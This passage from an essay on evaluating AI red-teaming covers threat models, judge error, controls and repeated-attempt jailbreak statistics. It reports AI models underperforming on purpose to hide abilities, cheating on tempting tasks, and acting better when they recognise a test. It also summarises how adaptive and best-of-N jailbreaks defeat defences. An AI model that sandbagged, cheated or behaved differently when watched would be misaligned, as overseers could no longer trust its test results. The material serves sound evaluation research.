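*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a probabilistic threat model that shows where such a record fits. The model has three parts, written (*s*, *D*, *C*). The success criteria *s* assign 1 to a response that is in fact undesirable, given the request, and 0 to any other. The goal distribution *D* gives the probability of each harmful request, and the test's list of goals is supposed to be a sample from it. The conditions *C* are the constraints, resources, information and other factors that govern the attack. A measured success rate estimates the probability that an attack under *C* achieves a goal drawn from *D*, as judged by *s*. Two tests that differ in any of the three parts therefore estimate different probabilities.

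Nearly everything the attacker was given belongs under *C*, including attempts, time, money, accounts, skill, tools, inside knowledge and feedback. *C* also covers whether testers could develop attacks on the target itself or had to transfer them from another model. The number of attempts also needs a rule for combining their results, which Chouldechova and colleagues treat as a separate element. They describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had one.

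The choice of goals belongs under *D*, and it can change the headline number even if the attacker stays the same. Say the chatbot's testers succeed at 10 percent of romance scams and 40 percent of investment scams. If the list contains equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 25 percent. If 70 percent of the crew's real scams are romance scams and the rest are investment scams, the relevant rate is 19 percent. A worse problem is that some lists include goals that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that a large comparison of jailbreaks had used as forbidden political requests. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine.

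Nobody can apply *s* directly, so tests use a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Take two models that each truly give in half the time, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time about both. If it catches 90 percent of the successes against the first model and wrongly counts 30 percent of the failures, the measured rate is 60 percent. With 76 and 16 percent for the second model, it is 46 percent. The models are equally safe and one looks much worse. The record should therefore include the judge's error rates for each target, next to the success criteria. (Oracle access to the judge, if the testers have it, goes under *C*.)

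Evaluators can rarely fill gaps in these records afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. A log detailed enough to re-examine has a line for every attempt, with the time, the affordances the attacker had, the response and the verdict.

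### Instructions to the testers

The testers' instructions can affect all three parts of the threat model, since they may name the goals, define harm and suggest methods. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length, examples, definitions of harm and time limits. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words.

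The researchers took real instructions from five organisations: Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan, and AISI. An AI model rewrote each set to ask for one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran every attack against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable responses. The attacker, its method and the AI judge stayed the same throughout.

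| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0, 14.9 or 19.2 percent |
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly or very specifically | 18.3, 16.1 or 17.3 percent |
| With or without examples | 21.7 or 14.4 percent |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1 or 18.7 percent |

The direction of an effect could depend on the type of harm. Going from the broadest to the most specific instructions lowered the success rate from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for harm to autonomy, but raised it from 20.7 to 22.7 percent for psychological harm. This is why the invented record has "unknown" in its last row.

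The researchers fitted a statistical model to compare the effects of instructions and targets. A typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, compared with 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the template (the organisation's original text). Those changes would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 21, 20 and 19 percent, respectively. The template figure excludes the effects of length, examples and definitions, which the model counts separately. The instructions as a whole, including the harm they name, therefore shifted the results nearly as much as the choice of target, but there is no good evidence that wording alone had so large an effect.

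I would not rely heavily on the near-tie. Three of the five targets came from Mistral and the other two from the GLM family, so a more varied set might have made the target look more important. The examples and definitions came with the five templates rather than being assigned at random, so some other feature of those templates could explain their apparent effects. All the factors together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns still held when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. AI models carried out all the attacks, so it is still unknown whether human testers respond to instructions in the same way.

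Even a much smaller effect would justify recording the instructions, since copying them takes little effort. Where the full text would be dangerous to publish, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing it along the thirteen dimensions. They say a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions. That seems right, and it seems equally true of an exercise that found little harm in some area, because the testers may never have been told to look there. But a capability claim based on a single success can be interpreted without them.

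### How cryptanalysts report impractical attacks

Cryptanalysts, who look for ways to break ciphers, regularly publish attacks that nobody could carry out. They avoid most of the resulting confusion by stating what each attack requires in a standard form. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the convention for AES, the cipher used in web browsers, Wi-Fi and bank cards. Time is measured in AES encryptions, data in matching pairs of plain and encrypted text the attacker must obtain, and memory in 128-bit blocks stored. Papers also state the access model, meaning what the attacker can see or choose.

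AES-256 has a 256-bit key and encrypts each block of data in 14 rounds. *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presents the first attack on all 14 rounds that works for every key. The attacker needs unusual access: they must be able to encrypt and decrypt data under four secret keys, and to choose the mathematical relation between the keys without knowing them. With that access, the attack takes 2^99.5 encryptions, compared with 2^256 for trying every key.

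This broke the cipher by academic standards, but a billion computers each performing a billion encryptions per second would need about 28,000 years to complete the attack, which would also require 2.4 trillion terabytes of memory. Biryukov and Khovratovich themselves wrote that it was no threat to practical applications. In the same year, *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES Variants* (Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues, 2009) described attacks on weakened versions with fewer rounds.

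| Attacker's access to AES-256 | Rounds broken, of 14 | Time | Data | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown key | 10 | 2^253 | 2^111 | 2^211.2 |
| Related keys | 10 | 2^45 | 2^44 | 2^33 |
| Related keys | 14 | 2^99.5 | 2^99.5 | 2^77 |

A cipher's security margin is the number of rounds it has beyond those the best known attack can break. AES-256 has a margin of four rounds against an attacker with one unknown key, and none against an attacker with related keys. The first figure leaves out a family of attacks that are barely faster than trying every key. Cryptographers could therefore treat the 2009 result as a loss of margin under one access model, without declaring AES broken or dismissing the attack.

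The first two rows also show how much an affordance helps the attacker. With related keys, breaking ten rounds takes 2^208 times less work. Mouha warns that papers may calculate their figures differently, but no such difference would explain a gap that large.

An AI evaluator could likewise report attempts, expert hours, computing and access, and give a separate result for each level of access. These measures will be less uniform than a count of AES encryptions, because the work done in an expert hour varies. The record also needs the version and the date, because a company may change its filters during the test, whereas a published cipher stays fixed.

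### Leg-ups in tests of banks

European bank regulators have dealt with the different problem of testers getting stuck. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) uses the TIBER-EU framework for this. Red-team testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders don't know about the test, but a small control team inside the bank does.

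If the testers can't get any further and have no reasonable alternative, the control team may give them a leg-up, such as access to the internal network or information about a target system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the testers to list the possible leg-ups in the plan, stating what each one involves, who grants it and by when, and how to ask for it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the report to list the leg-ups granted, any departures from the plan, and the attack paths that failed.

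A documented leg-up lets the bank assess both its outer and inner defences in one test. Suppose the testers spend six weeks failing to get in, receive an ordinary employee's login, and reach the payment system four days later. The outer defences held for six weeks, but the inner ones were poor. Without the leg-up, the bank would have learned nothing about its inner defences, and without a record of it, the directors would think the testers had broken in from outside. When one filter stops every attack, AI evaluators could do the same by switching it off, recording the date, and testing the defences behind it.

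The ECB also wants the report to include the level of sophistication the attack needed. Its example is a test that simulates a hostile state, where an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have been enough. This suggests adding a column to the affordance record, filled in after the test, for how much of each allowance the attacker used. If the chatbot's testers had 200 attempts and succeeded on the ninth, without looking at the safeguard policy or the feedback, the generous allowance made no difference to that success.

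### Late additions and unsupported objections

Testers often receive new affordances partway through a test for good reasons. Suppose the chatbot's testers had started without the safeguard policy and achieved 2 of the 60 goals in three days. Someone then sent them the policy so that the rest of the week wasn't wasted, and they achieved 21 more. A report of "23 of 60 goals in one week" would be accurate but very misleading, because the testers achieved only 3 percent of the goals with knowledge similar to the crew's. The evaluator can fix this by recording when the testers received the policy and counting the two periods separately. Even then, the policy may not account for all of the increase, since the testers had also had three days of practice.

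The other common failure is to call an attacker unrealistic without evidence about real ones. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) criticize AI red teams for often speculating about threats without using real-world intelligence. They cite a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported a pre-engagement stage, when conventional security teams agree on the threat model and the rules. They recommend building profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and the system's own logs, and updating them often.

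Daemen and Rijmen (2012), who designed AES, argued the point well in *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES*. They tried to write rules of access that would permit the 2009 attack. Their first version was so generous that an attacker could recover 160 bits of key from any cipher in about 500 queries, so success under those rules would show nothing particular about AES. To exclude this general attack and still permit the 2009 one, they needed exceptions tailored to the 2009 attack, and they called the result contrived. They had an interest in defending AES, but anyone can check their argument. They also conceded that the 2009 attack had very likely contributed to later attacks that need no related keys.

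Daemen and Rijmen's case is weaker on what the cipher was supposed to withstand. Biryukov and Khovratovich point out that resistance to related-key attacks was one of the original design goals, but by 2012 Daemen and Rijmen were asking whether it should be a requirement at all. They may be right, but a decision to drop a requirement is easier to trust when it is made before the attack.

TIBER-EU reduces the temptation by having a threat intelligence provider describe the likely attackers before the testers write their plan. An AI company could ask its fraud or abuse team to fill in the second and third columns of the record before anyone sees a result. Where that team has no evidence, it should write "assumed" and the name of the person who made the assumption. TIBER-EU also allows a scenario with techniques that the testers expect but nobody has yet seen, so a lack of precedent is no reason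 to drop an attack from the test.

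## What an attack's success or failure proves

If testers can do everything that real attackers can do and still fail, the real attackers should fail too. This dominance argument is the main reason to find a failed attack by an overpowered adversary reassuring. If the testers succeed, however, their success is weak evidence that real attackers would. A locksmith with the blueprints and a free weekend might open a vault that a burglar with ten minutes could not.

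We can infer that real attackers would fail where a red team failed only if the red team is at least as good as they are at every kind of attack. Otherwise, a real attacker might succeed with a method the red team lacked, as a burglar with a drill might get through a door when a locksmith couldn't pick the lock.

### How the dominance argument fails

An affordance record helps check whether the testers match the real attackers on every row. In the invented test of scam messages, the fraud crew had more time and more languages than the testers, so it might succeed where they failed. Other gaps will still be missing from the record, because nobody can list the ideas the testers didn't have.

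For example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, yet it loses to most amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to make a particular kind of blunder, and human experts have learned to do the same.

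The program that found KataGo's weakness was very bad at ordinary Go, but it could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. KataGo had already trained against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor without curing the weakness. Yet anyone who wanted to test KataGo against an overpowered opponent would naturally have picked the best player available, perhaps another copy of KataGo. So we can't rank attackers on a single scale of strength and assume that if the testers fail, every weaker attacker would fail too.

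A defence may also work only against the attack used to test it. Wang and colleagues first trained an attack that tricked KataGo into ending games too early. They then added a rule that made this impossible and trained a new attack against the patched version. The new attack used a different trick and won 1,007 of 1,052 games, with KataGo playing well above the level of the best humans. Anyone who had retested the patched version with the old attack would have thought the problem was solved.

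Defences for language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, although a fixed set of attacks had succeeded in none of them. The original figures may all have been accurate, but they were for attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

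Training can tune a model to a test without anyone intending it. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks, which are supposed to measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

A low success rate can result from a strong defence or from attackers who didn't try very hard, so it helps to report effort as well as success. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 red-teamers competed for bounties by attacking a small OpenAI model before and after training that taught it which instructions take priority. Their success rate fell from 36.2 to 11.7 percent, and to 7.1 percent when a monitor also checked the model's output. They made more attempts per task against the hardened versions, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the fall.

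### How much a result should change the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to put numbers on this. Call a system unsafe if releasing it carries an unacceptable risk of harm, and safe if the risk is acceptable. A safe system in this sense may still break under a heavy enough attack. Let *q*1 be the chance that the test attack succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*0 the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The result changes the odds that the system is unsafe as follows:

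- after a success, multiply the odds by *q*1/*q*0
- after a failure, multiply the odds by (1 − *q*1)/(1 − *q*0)

These multipliers are likelihood ratios. Kaur measures them in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds and zero bits leaves them unchanged.

If the dominance argument held perfectly, *q*1 would be 1, since the testers would break every system that real attackers could break. A failed attack would then prove the system safe. Missing ideas, tuned defences and lazy testers all lower *q*1, so that a failed attack is only strong or weak evidence of safety.

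| Attack | *q*1 | *q*0 | Evidence of danger from a success | Evidence of safety from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpowered attacker | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Weak attacker | 0.05 | 0.001 | 5.64 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Kaur's discriminating campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Kaur's undiscriminating campaign | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.08 bits | 0.58 bits |

None of these rates comes from a real attack, and Kaur says that the ones for the two campaigns are only illustrative.

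Suppose you initially think a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If the overpowered attacker breaks it, the probability that it is unsafe rises from 50 to 51 percent. If that attacker fails, the probability drops to 2 percent. A success by the weak attacker raises the probability from 50 to 98 percent, while a failure lowers it to 49 percent. A break by a team of experts and a clean result from a quick test are therefore both close to worthless as evidence about risk, though people often find the break alarming and the clean result comforting.

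Kaur's two campaigns break unsafe systems equally often, but five independent failures of the undiscriminating campaign provide 2.92 bits, less than a single failure of the discriminating one. If *q*0 were also 0.9, no number of failures would provide any information. A report that gave only the campaigns' attack success rates against unsafe systems would make them look equally good.

For AISI's experts, given enough time, *q*1 and *q*0 are probably both close to 1. Their breaking another model is therefore almost no evidence that it is riskier than the others, so the number of hours they needed is more useful.

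An overpowered attacker's failure is valuable partly because it is rare. At even odds, the overpowered attacker in the table would fail in only about one test in 40. Evaluators who have a choice should usually prefer an attack like the discriminating campaign, because both its success and its failure are informative.

### Why a success can prove a capability but not a risk

The overpowered attacker's success provides only 0.07 bits of evidence about whether the system is unsafe, but it can settle whether anyone can break the system under the test's conditions. If nobody could, a success would appear only by mistake, such as when a judge misreads a harmless answer. Kaur calls the probability of such a mistake ε. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that someone can break the system under those conditions by 1/ε. If ε is 1 percent, the odds increase by a factor of 100, which is 6.6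 bits of evidence.

Comparing these 6.6 bits with another test's evidence about risk would be wrong, because the two concern different questions. Kaur gives an example in which this mistake makes one harmful output look 18 times as informative as a clean run of 520 prompts. When both results are evidence about the same question about the harm rate, the ratio is 1.7.

The factor of 1/ε also explains why an evaluator should reproduce a success before reporting it. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple text-matching scorers fire on about 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless replies. If one attempt in 100 really succeeds, about 97 percent of the successes such a scorer reports are false. The evaluator has to repeat the attack and have someone competent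 read the reply, because running the same scorer on the same reply again doesn't help. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out any that the scorer had wrongly counted as successes.

Failures are much weaker evidence about capability. Kaur says that when the harmful output is rare, a clean benchmark barely changes the odds of a capability claim, however many prompts it contains. That seems too strong. If a capable model would produce the output once in 1,000 prompts, 10,000 prompts without it would be very good evidence that the model isn't capable. But Kaur is right if the output would appear only in response to one peculiar request that nobody has thought of, because the number of other requests is then irrelevant.

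### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied across trials only if the trials are independent. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the prompts separately. One failure of the undiscriminating campaign provides 0.58 bits of evidence. Counting its 100 prompts as 100 failed campaigns would give 58 bits, enough to move an evaluator from near-certainty that a system is dangerous to near-certainty that it is safe.

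A second trial starts again with a different person or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Even then, the trials may not be independent. Suppose that nine unsafe systems in ten have a flaw that every team finds, and the tenth has a flaw that no team knows how to look for. Suppose also that one safe system in ten breaks, and that it is the same one for every team. Each team then has *q*1 = 0.9 and *q*0 = 0.1. Failures by five teams would provide 15.85 bits if their results were independent, but here they provide only 3.17, because the other four teams always fail when the first one does. Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases. Red-teamers read the same papers and post on the same forums, so their failures are bound to be correlated to some extent.

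The choice of unit can also hide how often a model's responses are harmful. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its 2023 safety report for Claude 2 that for four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That suggests a rate of 0.3 to 3.1 percent per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for release, because users receive responses, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

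### Positive and negative controls

To estimate *q*1, an evaluator needs a positive control, a system known to have the weakness or ability in question. The company with the scam problem could take old versions of its chatbot that fraudsters had used and slip them in among the targets without telling the testers. If the testers break 18 of 20 old versions, their failure to break the new one is evidence that it lacks the weakness, but if they break only three, it is very weak evidence. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build models that could act as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

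Twenty controls are still far too few to justify the 5.64 bits listed in the table for the overpowered attacker's failure. If the testers broke all 20, the company could be 95 percent confident only that *q*1 was above 0.86. Showing with the same confidence that *q*1 was at least 0.999 would take about 3,000 controls without a miss. The evidence from a failure depends mostly on how often the attack misses, and a very strong attacker misses too rarely for testers to estimate that rate from 20 controls.

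Controls are also biased towards known weaknesses. Before 2022, a set of positive controls for Go programs would have included the blunders players had noticed, but not the one that beat KataGo. A measured *q*1 therefore tends to be too high for the unknown weaknesses that worry people most.

Negative controls, which are systems known to lack the weakness, are just as necessary. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used both kinds of control to test methods of detecting models that hide their abilities. One team trained two models to underperform unless they received a password. Their performance with the password proved that they had the ability. The team also prepared three models that didn't hide their abilities, some with odd but harmless habits. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, spent 160 hours examining all five. It flagged all three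 negative controls and one of the underperforming models, and concluded that only the other underperforming model should be deployed. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Taken at face value, the first result gives *q*1 = 0.5 and *q*0 = 1, so a flag from this team would be evidence of innocence. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that their ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate such rates. The team's methods had mostly worked in the practice round, so testing them only on those models would have made them look much better than they were. If the test had included no innocent models, people might have credited the second team with catching half the guilty ones.

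*q*0 is usually harder to estimate than *q*1. A company can prove that a system is unsafe by breaking it the way a real attacker would, but to collect a set of safe systems it must already know that they are safe, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on *q*0 when there is no estimate, because this errs toward understating the evidence. The bound can make a large difference. If *q*0 for the overpowered attacker is 0.99 instead of 0.95, its failure provides 3.3 bits of evidence instead of 5.6, and telling the two values apart would take attacks on about a hundred safe systems.

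*IH-Challenge* provides about the closest thing to a measured pair of *q*1 and *q*0. If we use the original model's 36.2 percent as *q*1 and the hardened model's 11.7 percent as *q*0, a red-teamer's success at one task provides 1.6 bits of evidence and a failure provides 0.5. But the hardened model isn't known to be safe, so 11.7 percent could be far too high for *q*0. The results therefore help to identify which of the two models someone is attacking, but not to decide whether either is fit for release.

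### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, *q*1 falls, and an older positive control may not reveal the drop. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that this mainly affects tests of what a model can do or tends to do. It matters much less for attacks on a model's safeguards, because those tests depend less on how the model chooses to present itself.

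*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from one task, but they illustrate the problem. Suppose an evaluator includes the line, uses Fable 5.1 as the positive control, and sees Fable 5.2 complete ten independent runs without cheating. If the evaluator assumes that a dishonest Fable 5.2 would cheat as often as Fable 5.1, the ten clean runs seem to provide about 11 bits of evidence that Fable 5.2 never cheats. With Fable 5.2's own rate of 7 percent, they provide about 1 bit.

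Nobody has a good way yet to correct for the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 open-weight models could distinguish tests from real use better than chance. How well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed and how controllable that change was varied independently, so no single awareness score can provide the correction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises a similar problem with the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, but gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

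METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or makers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which was in effect an accidental positive control. METR also said that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence rested partly on evidence from outside the tests.

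### What zero harms in 520 prompts establishes

Most clean results come from fixed lists of prompts. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520. If a model's true harm rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful output is (1 − *p*)^520. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, so a clean run gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives nearly the same bound, so with 2,100 prompts it is about one in 700.

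The bound is useful if a harm rate of one in 174 would be acceptable, but it does little to rule out rarer harms. A model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts still has a 59 percent chance of a clean run on AdvBench.

Benchmarks also contain many variations on the same request. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the outcomes within each family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to roughly 2 percent, and it applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur found that AdvBench and another benchmark differ markedly from ordinary users' requests. They may still resemble what real attackers send, but there seems to be no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with.

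A harmful output on a benchmark can also be evidence that a model is safe, depending on which harm rates are being compared. Suppose a test of 520 prompts is used to judge whether a model's harm rate is 1 percent (unsafe) or 0.5 percent (safe). An unsafe model should produce about five harmful outputs on average, and a safe one between two and three. A single harmful output therefore provides 2.8 bits of evidence for safety, compared with 3.8 bits for none at all. If the rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, a single harmful output is evidence that the model is unsafe, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run would be that the model is safe.

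### How much evidence a release needs

The evidence a company needs before release depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and *O* the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. To minimise the expected cost, the company should release only if the odds after the test are at most 1/*L*. The test must therefore multiply the odds by no more than

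τ = 1/(*L* × *O*).

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, and so needs τ = 0.01, or 6.6 bits of evidence. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from half that rate then takes 915 independent prompts, all clean. The number rises to 9,204 for a rate of 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

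Attacks that discriminate well need far fewer failures to meet the same standard. Three independent failures of Kaur's discriminating campaign would satisfy the regulator, compared with 12 of the undiscriminating one. The weak attacker would have to fail 92 times, and the overpowered attacker twice, since its first failure provides only 5.6 of the 6.6 bits required. For rare and catastrophic harms, improving the attack is therefore usually better than adding prompts, provided that someone has measured *q*1 and bounded *q*0.

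The prior odds matter as much as the costs. A company that starts out thinking its model has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe needs only 2.4 bits of evidence at the same cost ratio, so it would release after the discriminating campaign failed once. The regulator, starting from even odds, would ask for two more failures. They could disagree this way even if they agreed completely about the test and about how bad a disaster would be, and arguing about the attacker's realism would not resolve it.

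## Results from unlimited attempts

The cheapest way to overpower a test attacker is to let it keep trying. Nobody has to leak a policy or build a tool, because the evaluator only has to leave the program running. A published success rate may come from a single try at each request or from 10,000, and the same model can look nearly safe in one report and nearly defenceless in another. (More tries also push a test towards the kind of attack whose success is little evidence of risk, since almost everything breaks in the end.)

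### From one try to many

Let *p* be the chance that one try gets a harmful answer to a particular request. The try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the success rate per attempt, *p*, is 2 percent, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. The chance reaches 50 percent after about 34 attempts.

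The formula applies to one request, but most published success rates are averages over a list of requests. An average doesn't show how the successes are distributed across those requests, which matters a lot once the attacker can try again. In this table, 2 percent of single attempts succeed against each of the three models.

| How the model fails | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
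| Every request succeeds 2 percent of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Half the requests succeed 4 percent of the time, the rest never | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 percent of requests always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Putting the average into the formula gives the top row, the highest figure that any mixture of requests with that average can produce. It is a valid upper limit if the tries are independent, but as an estimate it can be far too pessimistic.

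A defence that stops more individual tries can still let the attacker succeed on more requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences of the same open-weight model with 100 requests and 100 tries at each. A self-check, in which the model assesses a request before answering it, stopped 99.8 percent of individual tries, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6 percent. But the attacker got at least one harmful answer to 12 of the 100 requests against the self-check and to 10 against the classifier.

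The formula with the averages would have predicted at least one success on 18 requests for the self-check and 99 for the classifier. The classifier prediction is far too high because its successful tries, about 440 in total, came from only ten requests, with an average success rate of 44 percent. The self-check let through only about 20 tries, but they were spread over 12 requests.

### A comparison of 392 tries with one

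Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison of 392 attempts with a single attempt, made in a paper that introduced a new attack on Meta's model Llama 2. The paper reported a success rate of 89 percent for the new attack and 31 percent for an established one. The new attack sampled eight replies to each request under each of 49 model settings, picked the most promising of the 392, and was counted as successful if the judge found that reply harmful. The established attack got one reply per request. If a request produces a harmful reply just 1 percent of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one 98 percent of the time. The new attack could therefore have reached a high score without being any better than the established one, so the reported rates don't show whether it is better.

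Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on Llama 2 and collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20 percent under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose steadily as the settings made the output more random.

Both findings can be true because randomness spreads successes across more requests. If a new setting raises the attacker's success rate per try from 0 to 3 percent on ten requests and lowers it from 90 to 60 percent on one, the average stays the same. Over 49 tries per request, however, the attacker still almost always breaks the one whose rate dropped and now has a 78 percent chance of breaking each of the other ten, so it breaks nearly eight more requests on average than before.

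The researchers also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its output set to be very random. They got at least one harmful reply to 83 percent of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, had reported 88 percent for the best method on that model and less than 60 percent for most of the others, but it had tried the plain requests only once. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is not good evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repeating plain requests.

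Llama 2 came out in 2023, so we can't infer from these figures how a current model would do. But a new attack should still have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries, because otherwise its success may come from the repeated tries rather than the method.

### Judges that are wrong once in a hundred

More attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make mistakes. For a model that never says anything harmful, the judge-error formula of Chouldechova and colleagues reduces to *f*, the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags.

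If *f*, the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, is 1 percent, a single-try test of a perfectly safe model gives a success rate of 1 percent, which is a tolerable error. With 100 tries per request, 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, of the requests would be falsely counted as broken. To keep that figure below 5 percent with 100 tries, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless reply in 2,000.

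Common judges are nowhere near that good. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on identical replies. For one model, the attack success rate was 1.9 percent according to one judge, 7.7 percent according to another, and 5 percent according to a human annotator. Across two models, the annotator found 992 harmless replies, of which the judges wrongly flagged between six and 45. In a 100-try test with independent errors, the lowest and highest of those error rates would produce at least one false success on 45 and 99 percent of requests, respectively.

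Judges' errors probably aren't independent, though. The judge with 45 false alarms mostly misjudged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A judge like that would repeat its mistake on the same few requests, so the overall false rate would be lower than 99 percent. But a model that refused every request about bombs would appear to fail on nearly all of them.

This is another reason to have people read every reply the judge flags. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, did this for a sample of replies from one small model and found that only 14 percent of the replies flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent for another judge. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, read every flagged reply in their experiments and reclassified the false positives.

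This still leaves a smaller error in the opposite direction. Attack programs usually stop at the first success. If a person later overrules the judge, the request is recorded as unbroken, although the program might have broken it with a few more tries. Hughes and colleagues noticed that some models' success rates seemed to level off at high numbers of tries for this reason. Readers could easily mistake that leveling off for a limit on the attack. An evaluator can avoid the problem by resuming the attack after each overruled success.

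### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Thousands of tries at every request are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict what a large budget would achieve from the results of a small one. The work by Hughes and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest, because the models it tested are long outdated. Their program sent randomly varied versions of 159 requests up to 10,000 times each. They found that the success rate after *N* tries roughly followed a power law,

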